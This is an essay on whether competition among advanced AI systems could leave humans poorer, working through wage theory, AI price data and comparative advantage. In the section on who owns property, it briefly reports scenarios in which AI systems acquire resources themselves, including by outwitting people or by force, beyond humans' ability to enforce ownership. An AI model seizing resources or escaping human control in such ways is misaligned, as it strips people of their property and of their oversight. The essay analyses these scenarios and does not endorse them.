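# Could economic competition among advanced AI systems leave humans poorer, and which property rights would prevent it?

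## How could people become poorer in a growing economy?

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that AI systems outcompeting people in the economy is the same thing as AI making everyone rich. Others reply that a person who owns nothing but his labour could lose his livelihood, and in the worst case starve, even as the economy grows.

Both camps usually have artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, meaning AI that can do every kind of work humans do, including physical work through machines. No economy has yet run on such systems, so the arguments rest mostly on theory, and a fair amount of the disagreement is about what words mean. "Competition" can refer to two processes here, and "poorer" to three kinds of loss. Writers also often don't say who owns the machines, which may matter as much as how capable the machines are.

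### Two kinds of competition

The essay *Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)*, which makes the optimistic case, compares two otherwise identical AGIs. One carries out the wishes of its human owner. The other competes with its peers to sell services to humans, who own all the capital (produced equipment such as factories, computers and robots). The essay treats the two as equivalent for practical purposes. In both cases humans are the customers, and competition among sellers benefits customers by pushing prices down towards cost.

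AIs can also compete with humans. A translator and a translation system compete for the same clients, and a household and a data centre for the same electricity. Ordinary economics treats humans as agents and machines as objects. The economist Anton Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) instead treats both as entities that require spending to maintain or multiply themselves and supply work in return. Both absorb scarce resources to keep going (Darden School of Business, *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*), including some in fixed supply, such as land or energy. In this framework, machines of low productivity compete with humans for resources, while more productive ones can be "symbiotic", meaning that the economy supports more people with them than without them.

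The same AI system can drive both kinds of competition at once. A firm selling cheap AI legal advice lowers its clients' bills, takes work from lawyers and buys electricity that somebody else wanted. A lawyer who needs advice on her own divorce gains as a client and loses as a seller. *Malthusian Competition* regards supply and demand as the same law that governs animal populations, which grow until food, habitat or disease stops them. That may be a fair description of how markets settle, but it doesn't specify whether a particular person is a buyer or a seller, which is what the worry is about. Economists also have no finished theory to apply here. Hadfield and Koh (2025), surveying the economics of AI agents, list how such agents might interact with humans and with each other among the open questions.

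### Three meanings of "poorer"

A person's real wage is what their wage can buy, so it depends on which prices change. Suppose a worker earns 100 a week and spends 50 on food and rent and 50 on everything else. If AI cuts the price of everything else by 90% while demand for land triples the price of food and rent, the same basket costs 155. The worker can no longer afford it on the same pay, even though most goods have become much cheaper. Korinek expects a milder shift of this kind, because the goods humans consume take more human labour to make than the goods machines consume, so their prices fall more slowly.

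Total income is wages plus everything else a person receives, including dividends, interest, rent from property, pensions, welfare and gifts. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, finds it plausible that wages will eventually drop below subsistence (the income a person needs to stay alive), but adds that people might live well on other income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, go further and expect wages to collapse while living standards rise sharply. They have an interest in that conclusion, since they write for a company whose stated goal is to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They concede, though, that people who own almost nothing before full automation might starve.

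A person's share of all wealth can also shrink while their income soars. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander sets out an argument that AI would freeze these shares. If nobody can get ahead by working or founding a business, and everyone has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate and their ranking stays roughly the same. But just before that point, stock in AI companies might rise by orders of magnitude relative to everything else.

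An invented economy of three people shows how far these measures can diverge. Ana works and has some savings, mostly in ordinary companies. Ben works and has no savings. Cara lives on her investments, many of them in AI. Wealth earns 5 per cent a year throughout, and all figures are adjusted for price changes.

| | Real wage, before → after AGI | Total income | Share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
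| Ana | 40 → 10 | 50 → 60 | 10% → 5% |
| Ben | 40 → 10 | 40 → 10 | 0% → 0% |
| Cara | none | 90 → 950 | 90% → 95% |
| Everyone | 80 → 20 | 180 → 1,020 | 100% |

Total income rises more than fivefold. Ana's income rises, but her wage and her share of wealth fall. If her savings had grown as fast as Cara's, her share would have stayed at 10 per cent, but her wage would still have fallen by three quarters. Ben had no wealth to lose, but his wage and income both fall, and if staying alive costs 15 he cannot live on his pay. A transfer of 35 from Cara, under 4 per cent of her new income, would leave him better off than he was at the start. So the claim that AGI will make people poorer can be true of Ben, true of Ana by some measures, and clearly false of average income.

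### How a market sets pay

The standard account starts from the marginal product, which is the extra output from one more unit of an input. Suppose nine workers on a field harvest 108 sacks of grain and ten harvest 113, so the tenth adds 5. An employer who pays less than 5 will lose workers to a rival who can profit by offering slightly more, and no employer will pay more than the 5 sacks that the extra worker adds. Since the ten workers are interchangeable, each earns 5 sacks. Together they take 50, and the owner of the field keeps 63.

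Now a robot arrives that does the work of an eleventh worker, and the harvest rises from 113 sacks to 117. The last worker added contributes only 4 sacks, so each human's wage falls from 5 sacks to 4. The robot's owner collects 4 sacks for its work, and the landowner's share rises to 73. The ten workers are a fifth poorer even though output has grown. If they had jointly owned the field and the robot, their total income would have risen from 113 to 117, ignoring the robot's upkeep.

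Employers can often pay workers less than their marginal product. Trammell, an economist who worked through the theory of full automation in a February 2025 post, argues that this changes nothing essential as long as pay stays within some fixed fraction of the marginal product. That seems right about whether wages rise or fall. But the argument would fail if automation kept weakening workers' bargaining position, because the fraction would then shrink.

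The labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, falls from 44 per cent to 2 per cent in the table. Trammell points out that total wages equal output multiplied by the labour share, and that in almost any economic model full automation raises output and lowers the labour share, so theory alone does not settle whether total wages rise or fall. Suppose the labour share starts at 60 per cent and output grows tenfold. Total wages then stay level if the share falls to 6 per cent, double if it falls to 12 per cent, and halve if it falls to 3 per cent. A falling labour share is therefore poor evidence of falling pay. *Resolving the Automation Paradox* even estimates that the labour share in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages, so further automation should raise pay there. That result assumes competition and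 applies to some further automation of today's economies, in which machines still need people.

It also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that if all the inputs that can be expanded grow in the same proportion, output grows in that proportion too. Barnett illustrates this with an exact copy of the Earth, including every worker, tool and plot of land. The two planets together would produce twice as much as one. Returns are increasing if doubling the inputs more than doubles output, for instance because a bigger economy allows finer specialisation, and decreasing if output less than doubles.

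Decreasing returns usually come from a fixed factor, an input whose supply investment cannot expand. Land is the usual example. Barnett writes output as

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where L is labour, K capital, W land and A the level of technology, and the exponents add up to 1. Take 0.5 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.2 for land, purely as an illustration. Doubling all three inputs doubles output and leaves wages alone. Doubling only labour and capital, because nobody can build more land, multiplies output by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. There are now twice as many workers (some of them machines) sharing in a product that has not doubled, and the marginal product of each falls by about 13 per cent. Meanwhile the income of the landowners rises by 74 per cent. That income is rent, which here means whatever someone earns by owning a fixed factor, whether or not there is a tenant.

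How much this matters for AGI depends on how much natural resources such as land and energy limit production. Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation near present conditions, since natural resources account for only a small part of today's income. Barnett allows that wages might rise for many years after AGI, and expects land and energy constraints to put downward pressure on them once technology approaches its physical limits. The two positions are compatible, though people sometimes quote one against the other.

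History offers some support for the idea that scarcity determines who gets paid. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes a long pre-industrial age in which land was scarce and population grew until an additional worker produced only enough to live on. After the Industrial Revolution, capital and technology grew faster than population, labour became the scarce input, and wages rose in parallel with output, which grew roughly twentyfold in the advanced countries. AGI would end that scarcity, because machines could replace workers in every task. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) concludes that wages would then converge on the opportunity cost of the compute (computing capacity) needed to do the same work, which is the value of what that compute could have produced elsewhere. This result doesn't establish whether wages would be high or low. They could provide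 a good living if compute is very productive in its other uses.

### What property rights cover, and who might hold them

A property right is an enforceable claim to use something, keep others from using it, take its income and sell it. Different people can hold these powers over the same thing. A tenant, for example, uses a flat while the landlord collects the rent and may sell the flat. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) separate these powers in an imagined human "reservation", where people keep land and energy for their own use but may not sell them to AIs. This would let people go on consuming what they hold, however high its price rises.

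No property right guarantees its holder a wage or a price. A landlord who lets a field to a data centre instead of a farmer takes nothing that the farmer owned. Economists call a harm that reaches someone through changed prices a pecuniary externality, and it can occur even when everyone's property is fully respected. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that people would have insured themselves against such losses if they could have done so before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators. Hardly anyone has such insurance. Technical progress makes the winners' gains larger than the losers' losses, so the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead, provided redistribution is not too costly, but the market by itself does not make them do so.

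Everything said so far also takes a different form depending on who owns what, and there are three cases to keep apart.

*Humans own the AIs and all the capital.* Every payment for an AI's work then ends up with a human, so total human income rises with output. Ben can still be ruined, but other people have the means to help him. *Malthusian Competition* assumes this setting when it describes AGIs selling to humans, and *Life after work* uses it too.

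*AIs own property themselves.* Korinek and Stiglitz consider what might happen if humans do not or cannot assert ownership over AIs. In a 2018 account, Korinek lists the ways machines could come to command resources in an ordinary market. They might start with an endowment, or accumulate one by being more productive than humans or more patient about saving. They would not need to be conscious to do any of this. Part of the economy's output would then go to maintaining and copying AIs, and total human income, not only the income of people like Ben, could fall while output grew.

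*Nobody's property is secure.* Korinek also lists methods outside the market, from outwitting people to brute force, and gives computer viruses as an existing example. Analysing marginal products and rents helps little in this case, because a title to land is worth something only while somebody enforces it. *Malthusian Competition* makes its promise only "so long as property rights are respected", and Korinek and Stiglitz, on the other side of the dispute, attach the same condition to their reservation.

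An economy might also move from one case to another. Korinek and Stiglitz think humans could keep owning AIs somewhat more intelligent than themselves. They note that the people who set and enforce property rights have not always been the most intelligent, and that humans could threaten to switch off the computers. If the gap grew too wide, they suggest, humans would be like a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

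## Why might competition among AIs make everyone richer?

*Malthusian Competition* argues that supply and demand would limit AI systems that nobody controls, and uses the pet dog as an example. Dogs are a product that breeders supply to meet demand, and also animals that evolved to fill a niche, human companionship. On either description, the dogs that thrive are the ones people want to keep.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system that runs itself, because it still needs chips and electricity. If humans own all the chips and electricity, the system can get them only by earning money from humans, so it must offer something they want at a price its rivals can't beat. Systems that serve people badly run out of money and stop running. This seems to be why *Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)* treats a competing AI as equivalent to an owned one and expects no particular safety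 benefit from ownership. People who own no AI might even do better under competition, because competing systems have to pass most of the gains to customers through lower prices, whereas the owner of a uniquely capable system keeps most of what it earns.

The essay also considers the case where AIs own the capital. It supposes that most of its readers are among the richest 1 per cent of people on Earth, and that everyone else already knows what life is like when others hold the wealth and power. It argues that voluntary trade makes people richer, so "you will be better off than you are now", however bad such a world turned out to be.

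That last step needs more support than the essay gives it. A voluntary trade leaves each party at least as well off as if they had refused it, but they may still be worse off than before the other party arrived. Suppose a translator earns 30 a page until AI systems offer the same work for 3. If she accepts 3 a page, she gains compared with earning nothing, but she has still lost 27 a page. An optimist who claims she will end up richer than she is now has to show either that the things she buys become cheap enough to make up for the loss, or that her wage, in this job or another, doesn't fall in the first place. The essay appeals to comparative advantage (people can always make something while giving up less of other goods than AIs would), which needs a separate discussion, but there is also evidence on prices and a theorem about wages.

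### How lower costs reach buyers

Suppose a firm uses an AI system to review contracts at a cost of 20 per contract. Nobody would buy a review at a price of 100, and each price cut of 1 brings in one more customer. If the firm has no rivals, it earns the most by charging 60, which sells 40 reviews for a profit of 1,600. If its cost then halves to 10, its best price is 55, so it passes on only half of the saving to customers, and its profit rises to 2,025.

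When many firms sell the same review, a rival will undercut any price above cost. The price therefore settles near the cost of 20, and falls to near 10 when the cost halves. Buyers get the whole saving, and 90 of them buy a review instead of 45. Each firm would prefer to keep the saving, but it would lose its customers if it tried.

Prices can fall because competition squeezes sellers' margins or because production costs fall. In this example, the arrival of rivals cuts the price from 60 to 20, but it can do that only once. After that, buyers gain only as fast as costs fall. Long-run gains therefore require continuing technical progress as well as competition, and it helps to know which of the two has been driving AI prices so far.

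### What has happened to AI prices

Developers usually price access to language models per million tokens, where a token is a chunk of text about the size of a short word. To compare prices as models improved, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, held capability fixed using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In March 2023 GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and answered 33 per cent of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly. By December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 scored 53 per cent and cost $0.12. Epoch fitted a trend to GPT-4 and the five later models that each set a new low price for at least matching GPT-4's score, and found that the price fell about 40-fold a year. On other benchmarks and score thresholds, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls came at the end of the period, so Epoch was unsure they would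 last.

Price declines seem to have slowed, at least on a broader measure. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) estimated each model's capability from many benchmarks and tracked the price of a given capability across the whole market, instead of only the cheapest model that reaches a threshold. That price fell by about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, though the margin of error runs from 10 to 59 per cent and the estimate is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. The price fell during 2025 but not from January to July 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du 2026) found that token prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier, or falls of about 47 and 36 per cent a year. These rates are close to Zhu's, though Du's data go back to 2020.

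Sellers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Zhu finds that the price of a typical existing model fell only 7 per cent a year. Nearly all the gain to buyers came when a developer released a better model at about the price of an older one. Half of the total decline occurred in two months, February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese competitor, contributed the most to February's decline. This competition mainly benefits customers who switch to newer models. Zhu's figures come from published price lists, so they exclude any discounts that large customers negotiate.

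#### Tokens and tasks

People mostly want finished work rather than tokens. Newer models often use more tokens because they reason at length before answering. If the price per token falls by 40 per cent but a task needs three times as many tokens, the task costs 80 per cent more.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, allowed for this by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. Among the best-value models, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and October 2025. The data for software engineering were too thin to rule out no progress. Zhu reports that later work by Emberson and Roodman for Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a completed task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye repeated that figure in a September 2026 article for Epoch AI. At that rate,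 $100 of work would cost under $8 a year later.

Zhu could not confirm a fall in the cost per task. An earlier version of his paper reported a result on this, but he withdrew it. His token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to every earlier month, and his data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind the thirteenfold estimate. His margins of error are wide enough to include both rises and falls. This isn't evidence against Emberson and Roodman, and Zhu doesn't present it as such. I think these results show only that the cost of a benchmark task of fixed difficulty has probably fallen a lot, by an amount that is hard to determine. Benchmark tasks are also an imperfect stand-in for work that somebody pays for.

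Longer jobs could be an exception. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, compared the cost of AI work with the cost of having a person do it, and found that AI's cost as a share of the human cost was no higher for the long tasks models complete than for the short ones. But models fail at far more of the long tasks, and probably succeed at the cheap ones.

#### Competition or progress?

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Any company with the right hardware can sell access to such a model, so its price should stay close to cost, and a fall in that price should mostly reflect better technology. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attribute about a threefold fall in price per year to more efficient algorithms. Prices of closed models fell only slightly faster than those of open models,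 but mid-capability closed models had a sudden price drop that open ones did not, possibly because of competition. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* reports a wider gap between closed and open models, possibly because cheap open models forced down the prices of later closed models.

So technical progress appears to account for much of the fall in prices, and competition has passed a good part of the gain on to buyers, roughly as the optimistic case predicts. Buyers have tended to take that gain as higher quality rather than savings. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the total cost of running a benchmark on current models stayed flat or rose because people moved to larger models that reason for longer.

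None of this covers what happens to people as sellers. The price cut that saves the translator's clients money also means she faces a cheaper competitor.

### Can better technology lower wages?

The best formal support for the optimists comes from *Robot Arithmetic* (2017) by Caselli and Manning, two economists at the London School of Economics who wrote mainly for scientists worried about automation. They begin with a familiar chain of events, in which a firm replaces people with machines because that lowers its costs. Lower costs tend to mean lower prices, so customers can buy what they bought before and have money left over. They spend it on other things, which creates jobs in both old and new occupations. Caselli and Manning accept that this chain "might not be watertight", and build models to find out when it holds.

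The models compare economies that differ only in how advanced their technology is, after each has had time to build all the capital it wants. They give three results:

- **Result 1.** Better technology raises the average real wage, provided that investment goods (machines, buildings and other capital) do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods.
- **Result 2.** Even if investment goods do become relatively more expensive, the real wage of at least one type of worker must rise.
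- **Result 3.** If people can move freely between occupations, every type of worker gains. Differences in pay then only make up for differences in training and unpleasantness, so all wages rise or fall together, and by Result 2 they cannot all fall.

#### The proof with one good

The proof is short if the economy has one type of worker and makes one good, which people can eat, use up as a material or install as capital. Let its price be 1. Output is

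Y = F(L, X, K, θ)

where L is the fixed number of workers, X the materials, K the capital and θ (theta) the level of technology. A unit of materials costs 1. A unit of capital costs r + d a year, where r is the interest rate and d the rate at which capital wears out.

Competing firms add materials until the last unit adds exactly 1 to output, and capital until the last unit adds exactly r + d. Under constant returns to scale, paying every input its marginal product uses up the whole of output and leaves no profit. Workers therefore receive whatever remains after the other inputs have been paid for:

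wL = F(L, X, K, θ) − X − (r + d)K

Now let technology improve slightly. The same inputs produce more, which raises the right-hand side. Firms may also change how much material and capital they use, perhaps by a lot. But the last unit of material adds to output exactly what it costs, so a small change in materials has no effect on what is left for workers, and the same goes for capital. That leaves

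L × (change in w) = extra output from the same inputs

The right-hand side is positive, because that is what better technology means, so the wage rises.

The proof does not assume that new technology favours workers. Suppose that making 100 sacks of grain takes 10 workers and 400 units of capital, and that capital costs 10 per cent a year. Capital costs 40 sacks, and the workers share the other 60, or 6 each. An invention then lets 2 workers with 800 units of capital produce the same 100 sacks, so the other eight may lose their jobs. Capital now costs 80 sacks, which leaves 20 for the 2 workers, or 10 each. As long as the wage is below 10, firms using the invention make a profit, so they expand and compete for workers until the wage reaches 10. When all ten workers have jobs again, output is 500 sacks and the economy has 4,000 units of capital. Every worker earns two thirds more than before,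 even though the labour share has dropped from 60 to 20 per cent.

The result is older than Caselli and Manning realised. According to the economics blog Digitopoly, Herbert Simon had published a simpler version in 1965, after wondering why machines had not replaced workers as they had replaced horses.

### What the result depends on

The proof is valid, so anyone who expects better technology to lower all wages must reject at least one of its assumptions. In the invented economy of Ana, Ben and Cara, both workers' wages fell by three quarters, which can't happen with only one type of labour if the first three conditions below hold.

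| Condition | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| Constant returns to scale, with labour the only input in fixed supply | The owners of another scarce input take the gains |
| A constant interest rate | Capital becomes more expensive and its owners take the gains |
| No rise in market power | Firms with weaker competition keep the gains as profit |
| Investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods (needed for Result 1 only) | The average wage can fall, although some workers still gain |

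Better technology can lower wages if it drives up the interest rate. In the grain example, savers had to supply ten times as much capital without asking for a higher return. If they had supplied only 1,000 units, firms would have bid the cost of capital up to about 11.1 per cent a year. Firms would then use both methods of production, output would be 167 sacks, and the wage would be about 5.6, below the original 6. Simon thought this was the only way that better technology could lower real wages in his model. Caselli and Manning mention the possibility, but see no clear reason for interest rates to rise. In a comment on the Digitopoly post, however, Ben Moll wrote that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo were working on a model in which the result no longer holds, because savers do not supply unlimited capital at a fixed return.

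Even when firms have market power, at least one type of worker still gains from new technology if firms add a constant mark-up to their costs. This result can fail if the technology causes mark-ups to rise, as it might if one AI developer pulled far ahead of the rest. Competition among AIs helps workers in this case because it stops mark-ups from growing.

The condition on investment goods fits most data, which show their prices falling relative to those of consumer goods. Caselli and Manning do construct a case where the average wage falls, though they say it isn't meant to be plausible. One group of workers makes consumer goods and another makes machines. An invention makes machines much more useful for producing consumer goods, but no easier to build. The price of machines rises, and machine owners can gain so much that workers as a whole end up with less.

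Even when every condition holds, many people may lose. Result 1 concerns an average, and Caselli and Manning say that most workers could be worse off and that employers might not want some types of labour even for free. Taxing the workers who gain could compensate those who lose, without any tax on robots, but they expect this to be politically difficult, especially if the two groups live in different countries. They also assume that everyone's cost of living changes in the same way, so they don't account for workers whose food and rent become more expensive while everything else gets cheaper.

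Result 3 is more reassuring, and some evidence supports it. Over time, employment has shifted enormously between occupations while relative wages have changed only modestly. But the result relies on workers moving freely between occupations, and it is mostly young people choosing a career who do so. A fifty-year-old translator may not be able to retrain, and the result doesn't cover how long the adjustment takes. The working paper called a fall in all wages impossible, but the summary of the version published two years later, Caselli and Manning (2019), calls it "unlikely".

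Caselli and Manning make two further concessions that matter most for AGI. The first is that workers might not receive the gains from technology if another input were scarce. They think workers receive those gains now because labour is the main input in fixed supply. If robots needed some rare earth, the gains could go to whoever owned it. Caselli and Manning regard this as a different argument from the usual fears about automation, but the same mechanism lowered wages on the grain field in the previous section, where nobody could add more land.

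Caselli and Manning's other concession concerns robots that are "identical to (or better than) people". If firms can manufacture such robots, labour is no longer scarce, and the proof relied on that scarcity to show that the gains go to wages. Their model then ends in total abundance, with all wages and prices at zero, so we can't work out what a worker could buy by dividing wages by prices. They acknowledge that an economy could not reach this state instantly and that studying the transition would require a different model.

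## What does comparative advantage guarantee?

Comparative advantage gives people a fairly modest guarantee, which does not include a wage. Optimists argue that even if machines could do every job better than any person, people would still have a comparative advantage in something, and so would still have something to sell. The economics behind this argument is two centuries old, and nobody in the dispute has found a mistake in it.

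### Ricardo's wine and cloth

The economist David Ricardo formalised comparative advantage in 1817, using England and Portugal as his two producers. A unit of cloth takes 100 hours of work in England and 90 in Portugal. A unit of wine takes 120 hours in England and 80 in Portugal, so Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods. Without trade, England needs 220 hours to produce one unit of each and Portugal needs 170 (*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*).

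What matters for trade is how much of one good each country gives up to make the other. The 120 hours that England spends on a unit of wine could have produced 1.2 units of cloth. The 80 hours that Portugal spends could have produced only 0.89. Portugal therefore has a comparative advantage in wine and England in cloth. If England spends all 220 hours on cloth and Portugal spends all 170 on wine, they can both end up with more:

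| | Without trade | Output when each specialises | After swapping 1 cloth for 1 wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1 cloth, 1 wine | 2.2 cloth | 1.2 cloth, 1 wine |
| Portugal | 1 cloth, 1 wine | 2.125 wine | 1 cloth, 1.125 wine |

Nobody works longer than before. Any price between 0.89 and 1.2 units of cloth per unit of wine makes both countries better off, and the price determines how they divide the gain.

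A person also almost always has a comparative advantage in something. A commenter on *Will we ever run out of new jobs* imagines a person who takes one minute to spell-check a document and two minutes to choose the colours for a chart. If an AI does the spell-check in a microsecond, the person has no comparative advantage only if the AI takes exactly two microseconds to choose the colours. At any other ratio, both sides can gain from trading at some price, as long as arranging the trade costs less than the gain.

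### Gaining from trade and earning a living

Comparative advantage implies little about the level of pay, as an example on the economics site Econlib shows. One producer can make 10 units of wheat or 5 of steel, and a weaker one can make 1 of wheat or 2 of steel in the same time. If wheat and steel trade one for one, the stronger producer can grow wheat and swap it for 10 units of steel instead of making 5. The weaker one can make steel and swap it for 2 units of wheat instead of growing 1. But if survival required 3 units of wheat, the weaker producer would starve despite gaining from trade.

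The theorem also doesn't guarantee that pay stays as high as it was. As in the translator's case, it only compares trading with not trading. To see how pay can fall, we can imagine that Portugal is a hundred times larger. England can't weave enough cloth for a partner of that size, so the Portuguese have to make cloth as well as wine. They will do both only if an hour of either pays the same, so a unit of cloth must trade for 90/80, or 1.125, units of wine. Restrepo explains in a footnote on AGI that Ricardo's example requires only one of the two countries to specialise, and that a large enough partner makes both goods and sets their relative price.

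These are the best terms England could hope for. A hundred hours of English weaving buys 1.125 units of wine, whereas the English could make only 0.83 in that time. Suppose Portuguese weavers then need only 75 hours for a unit of cloth instead of 90. Cloth now trades for 75/80, or 0.94, units of wine. An English weaver's pay buys 17 per cent less wine than before, although she works as well as ever and the world has become more productive. She still gets more wine than the 0.83 units she could make herself, so the theorem still holds.

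If AI is the large partner, the price of a person's work follows what it would cost an AI to do the same work. This connects Ricardo's example to Restrepo's result that wages converge on the value of the compute needed to replace a worker.

Restrepo also explains why AIs would take on essential work, although a simple picture of specialisation suggests they would leave it to people. Suppose AIs did half the tasks in the economy and people did the other half. As compute grew, the AI half would expand while the human half stayed the same size. If growth depends on both halves, some of the compute would be better used in the human half. The only work left exclusively to people might be work that growth does not depend on. Restrepo suggests crafts, literature and hospitality as possible examples.

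### Scarce compute and good pay

The economics writer Noah Smith made a more ambitious argument in 2024, which *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes at length to rebut. Smith accepts that AI may become better than humans at every task, but thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that most people will still have well-paid jobs, many similar to today's. He reasons that something, such as chip-making capacity, will always limit the number of AIs, so the AIs that exist will be busy with the most valuable work, and anyone who moves one to a lesser job will give up what it would have earned.

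Comparative advantage could lead to good pay for humans. Suppose an hour of a data centre's time is worth 1,000 in drug research, and the same hour could do 20 hours' worth of human bookkeeping. A firm would have to pay 1,000 to use that hour for bookkeeping, so a human bookkeeper is cheaper at anything below 50 an hour. If drug research became ten times as valuable, she could charge up to 500, so she benefits from AI being so good at other work.

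Econlib published a similar argument in May 2026, using the example of a master weaver in nineteenth-century Lancashire. The master is better than his apprentice at every task, but leaves the apprentice to wind the bobbins because doing it himself would take time away from the loom. The article applies the same logic to radiologists. Algorithms now read chest X-rays better than radiologists do, but the compute needed to talk to one patient could instead be used to read thousands of other scans.

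The bookkeeper's 50 depends on what another hour of compute could earn elsewhere. If data centres multiply until only the less promising drug projects are left, and an extra hour on those is worth 100, she can charge at most 5. Her maximum also falls to 5 if an hour of compute is still worth 1,000 but better software lets it do 200 hours of bookkeeping. Smith's argument therefore holds only if compute stays scarce relative to its valuable uses. Whether it will depends on future chips, software and demand, and can't be deduced from Ricardo's theorem.

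The Econlib article gives two reasons to expect scarcity. One is a physical limit on how small transistors can get. Today's transistors have a gate pitch (the distance from one gate to the next) of about 48 nanometres, and the smallest possible gate is about 0.34 nanometres, the width of a carbon atom. The article infers that there is room for roughly a 140-fold improvement in density. It notes that this is less than the 280-fold fall between 2022 and 2024 in the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5.

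This comparison seems to me to weaken the article's argument. Transistors did not shrink anywhere near 280-fold in two years, so most of that saving must have come from elsewhere, including better software. An atomic limit on transistors doesn't prevent further savings of that kind, or stop anyone from building more chips. The article argues more persuasively that people find new uses for compute as it gets cheaper, so demand may grow faster than the cost falls. But it concedes that comparative advantage does not determine who gets the gains, and that sufficiently cheap compute would pull wages down.

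*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* raises several practical objections to Smith. Few patients would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate. Explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it. The work that suits people best may also change faster than they can retrain. A reader defended Smith on the first two points by arguing that AIs busy with fusion research or curing disease would be very expensive to divert, so people would accept slower and worse human work. That answer is reasonable for bookkeeping, where someone can correct a mistake, but much weaker for surgery.

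The essay's most important objection is that jobs also require resources that an AI might use more productively. A delivery driver needs a van, and a surgeon needs an operating theatre. If an AI gets more out of these than a person does, employing the person wastes them and may not be worthwhile even at very low pay. Smith partly accepts this. He agrees that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food, but he expects governments to prevent it. The essay fairly replies that this is a prediction about politics, not an argument from comparative advantage.

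In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, Maxwell Tabarrok points out that for three centuries low-skilled workers have competed with a growing number of people who are better than they are at everything, yet their incomes have risen a lot. Highly skilled people can't be in two places at once, so they leave plenty of work to others. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because it takes decades to raise and train another skilled person, whereas another copy of an AI needs only more hardware and power. One critic of the essay argued that if AIs did the same work using fewer physical resources than it takes to keep a human alive, humans would have a comparative advantage "only in theory", because those resources would be better spent on more AI labour.

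### Paperclips and staples

A reader of the optimistic essay on Malthusian competition had given a numerical example of the same objection. In it, a man owns only his labour and needs 1 unit of raw material a day to live. In an hour, he can turn 1 unit of material into either 1 paperclip or 2 staples. Then somebody invents an AI that can turn 1 unit an hour into either 3 paperclips or 3 staples. The AI takes 1 unit of material to build and 1 unit a day to run, and anyone may copy it.

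The man gives up 2 staples for each paperclip he makes, and the AI gives up only 1, so he has a comparative advantage in staples. The reader still concluded that nobody would hire him and that he would starve unless somebody supported him. The reader thought the example must violate some assumption of the theory but wasn't sure which.

The conclusion is correct. An AI that works around the clock uses 1 unit of material an hour, plus 1/24 of a unit to keep running, and makes 3 staples. Leaving aside the cost of building it, competition pushes the price of a staple down to

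(1 + 1/24) / 3 = 25/72, or about 0.35 units of material.

The man's 2 staples therefore sell for about 0.69 of a unit, but making them uses up one unit. An employer would lose 0.31 of a unit for every hour he worked, even if he were unpaid. Paperclips would be worse, since they sell for the same price and he makes only one. Including the cost of building the AIs would change this only if each AI wore out within about two hours.

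Part of his trouble is that he wastes material. But even if he matched the AI, turning each unit into 3 staples in an hour, he would add only 1/24 of a unit an hour, which is what it costs to run the AI he replaces. That is a third of a unit in an eight-hour day, so he would have to work 24 hours a day, as the AI does, to earn the 1 unit he needs.

He does better if something limits the number of AIs and buyers want more staples than those AIs can make, because the price then rises. At a price of p he earns 2p − 1 an hour, so an eight-hour day supports him once p reaches 9/16, or about 0.56.

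| | Price of a staple | Earnings in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can copy the AI | 0.35 | −2.4, so nobody hires him |
| The same, but he matches the AI's output | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| A cap on AIs, with high demand | 0.56 | 1 |
| A cap on AIs, with higher demand | 0.75 | 4 |

All figures are in units of raw material, and he needs 1 a day. The last two rows illustrate Smith's argument and show how strong the pressure against a cap would be. At a price of 0.56, each AI earns its owner about 15.5 units a day after running costs, so an extra one would repay its building cost in about an hour and a half.

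#### Which assumptions fail

In Ricardo's example, labour is the only input, each country keeps its own resources, and neither can make more workers at will. The paperclip economy breaks all of these conditions. Putting the man and one AI on separate islands, each with a stock of material that cannot leave, restores some of them. On his own, the man can make 1 paperclip in an hour. If he instead makes 2 staples and trades them at 3 staples for 2 paperclips, he gets 1.33 paperclips. The AI gets 1.5 staples for each paperclip it trades, compared with the 1 staple it could have made instead of that paperclip. Both gain, as Ricardo's theorem predicts.

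Adding more AIs to the other island would help the man. The rate would move towards 1 staple for 1 paperclip, at which an hour of his work would buy 2 paperclips, just as a larger Portugal gave England better terms. So copying AIs isn't enough to hurt him. It hurts him in the original example because he has to buy his material in the same market as the AIs and sell his staples at a price that barely covers the cost of the material the AIs use.

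Another reader pointed out that the textbook theory assumes people could survive without trading, for instance by growing food in their own gardens, and that many people have no garden. The man in the example has no material, so without trade he starves. Trade leaves him no worse off than that, but this doesn't guarantee that he survives.

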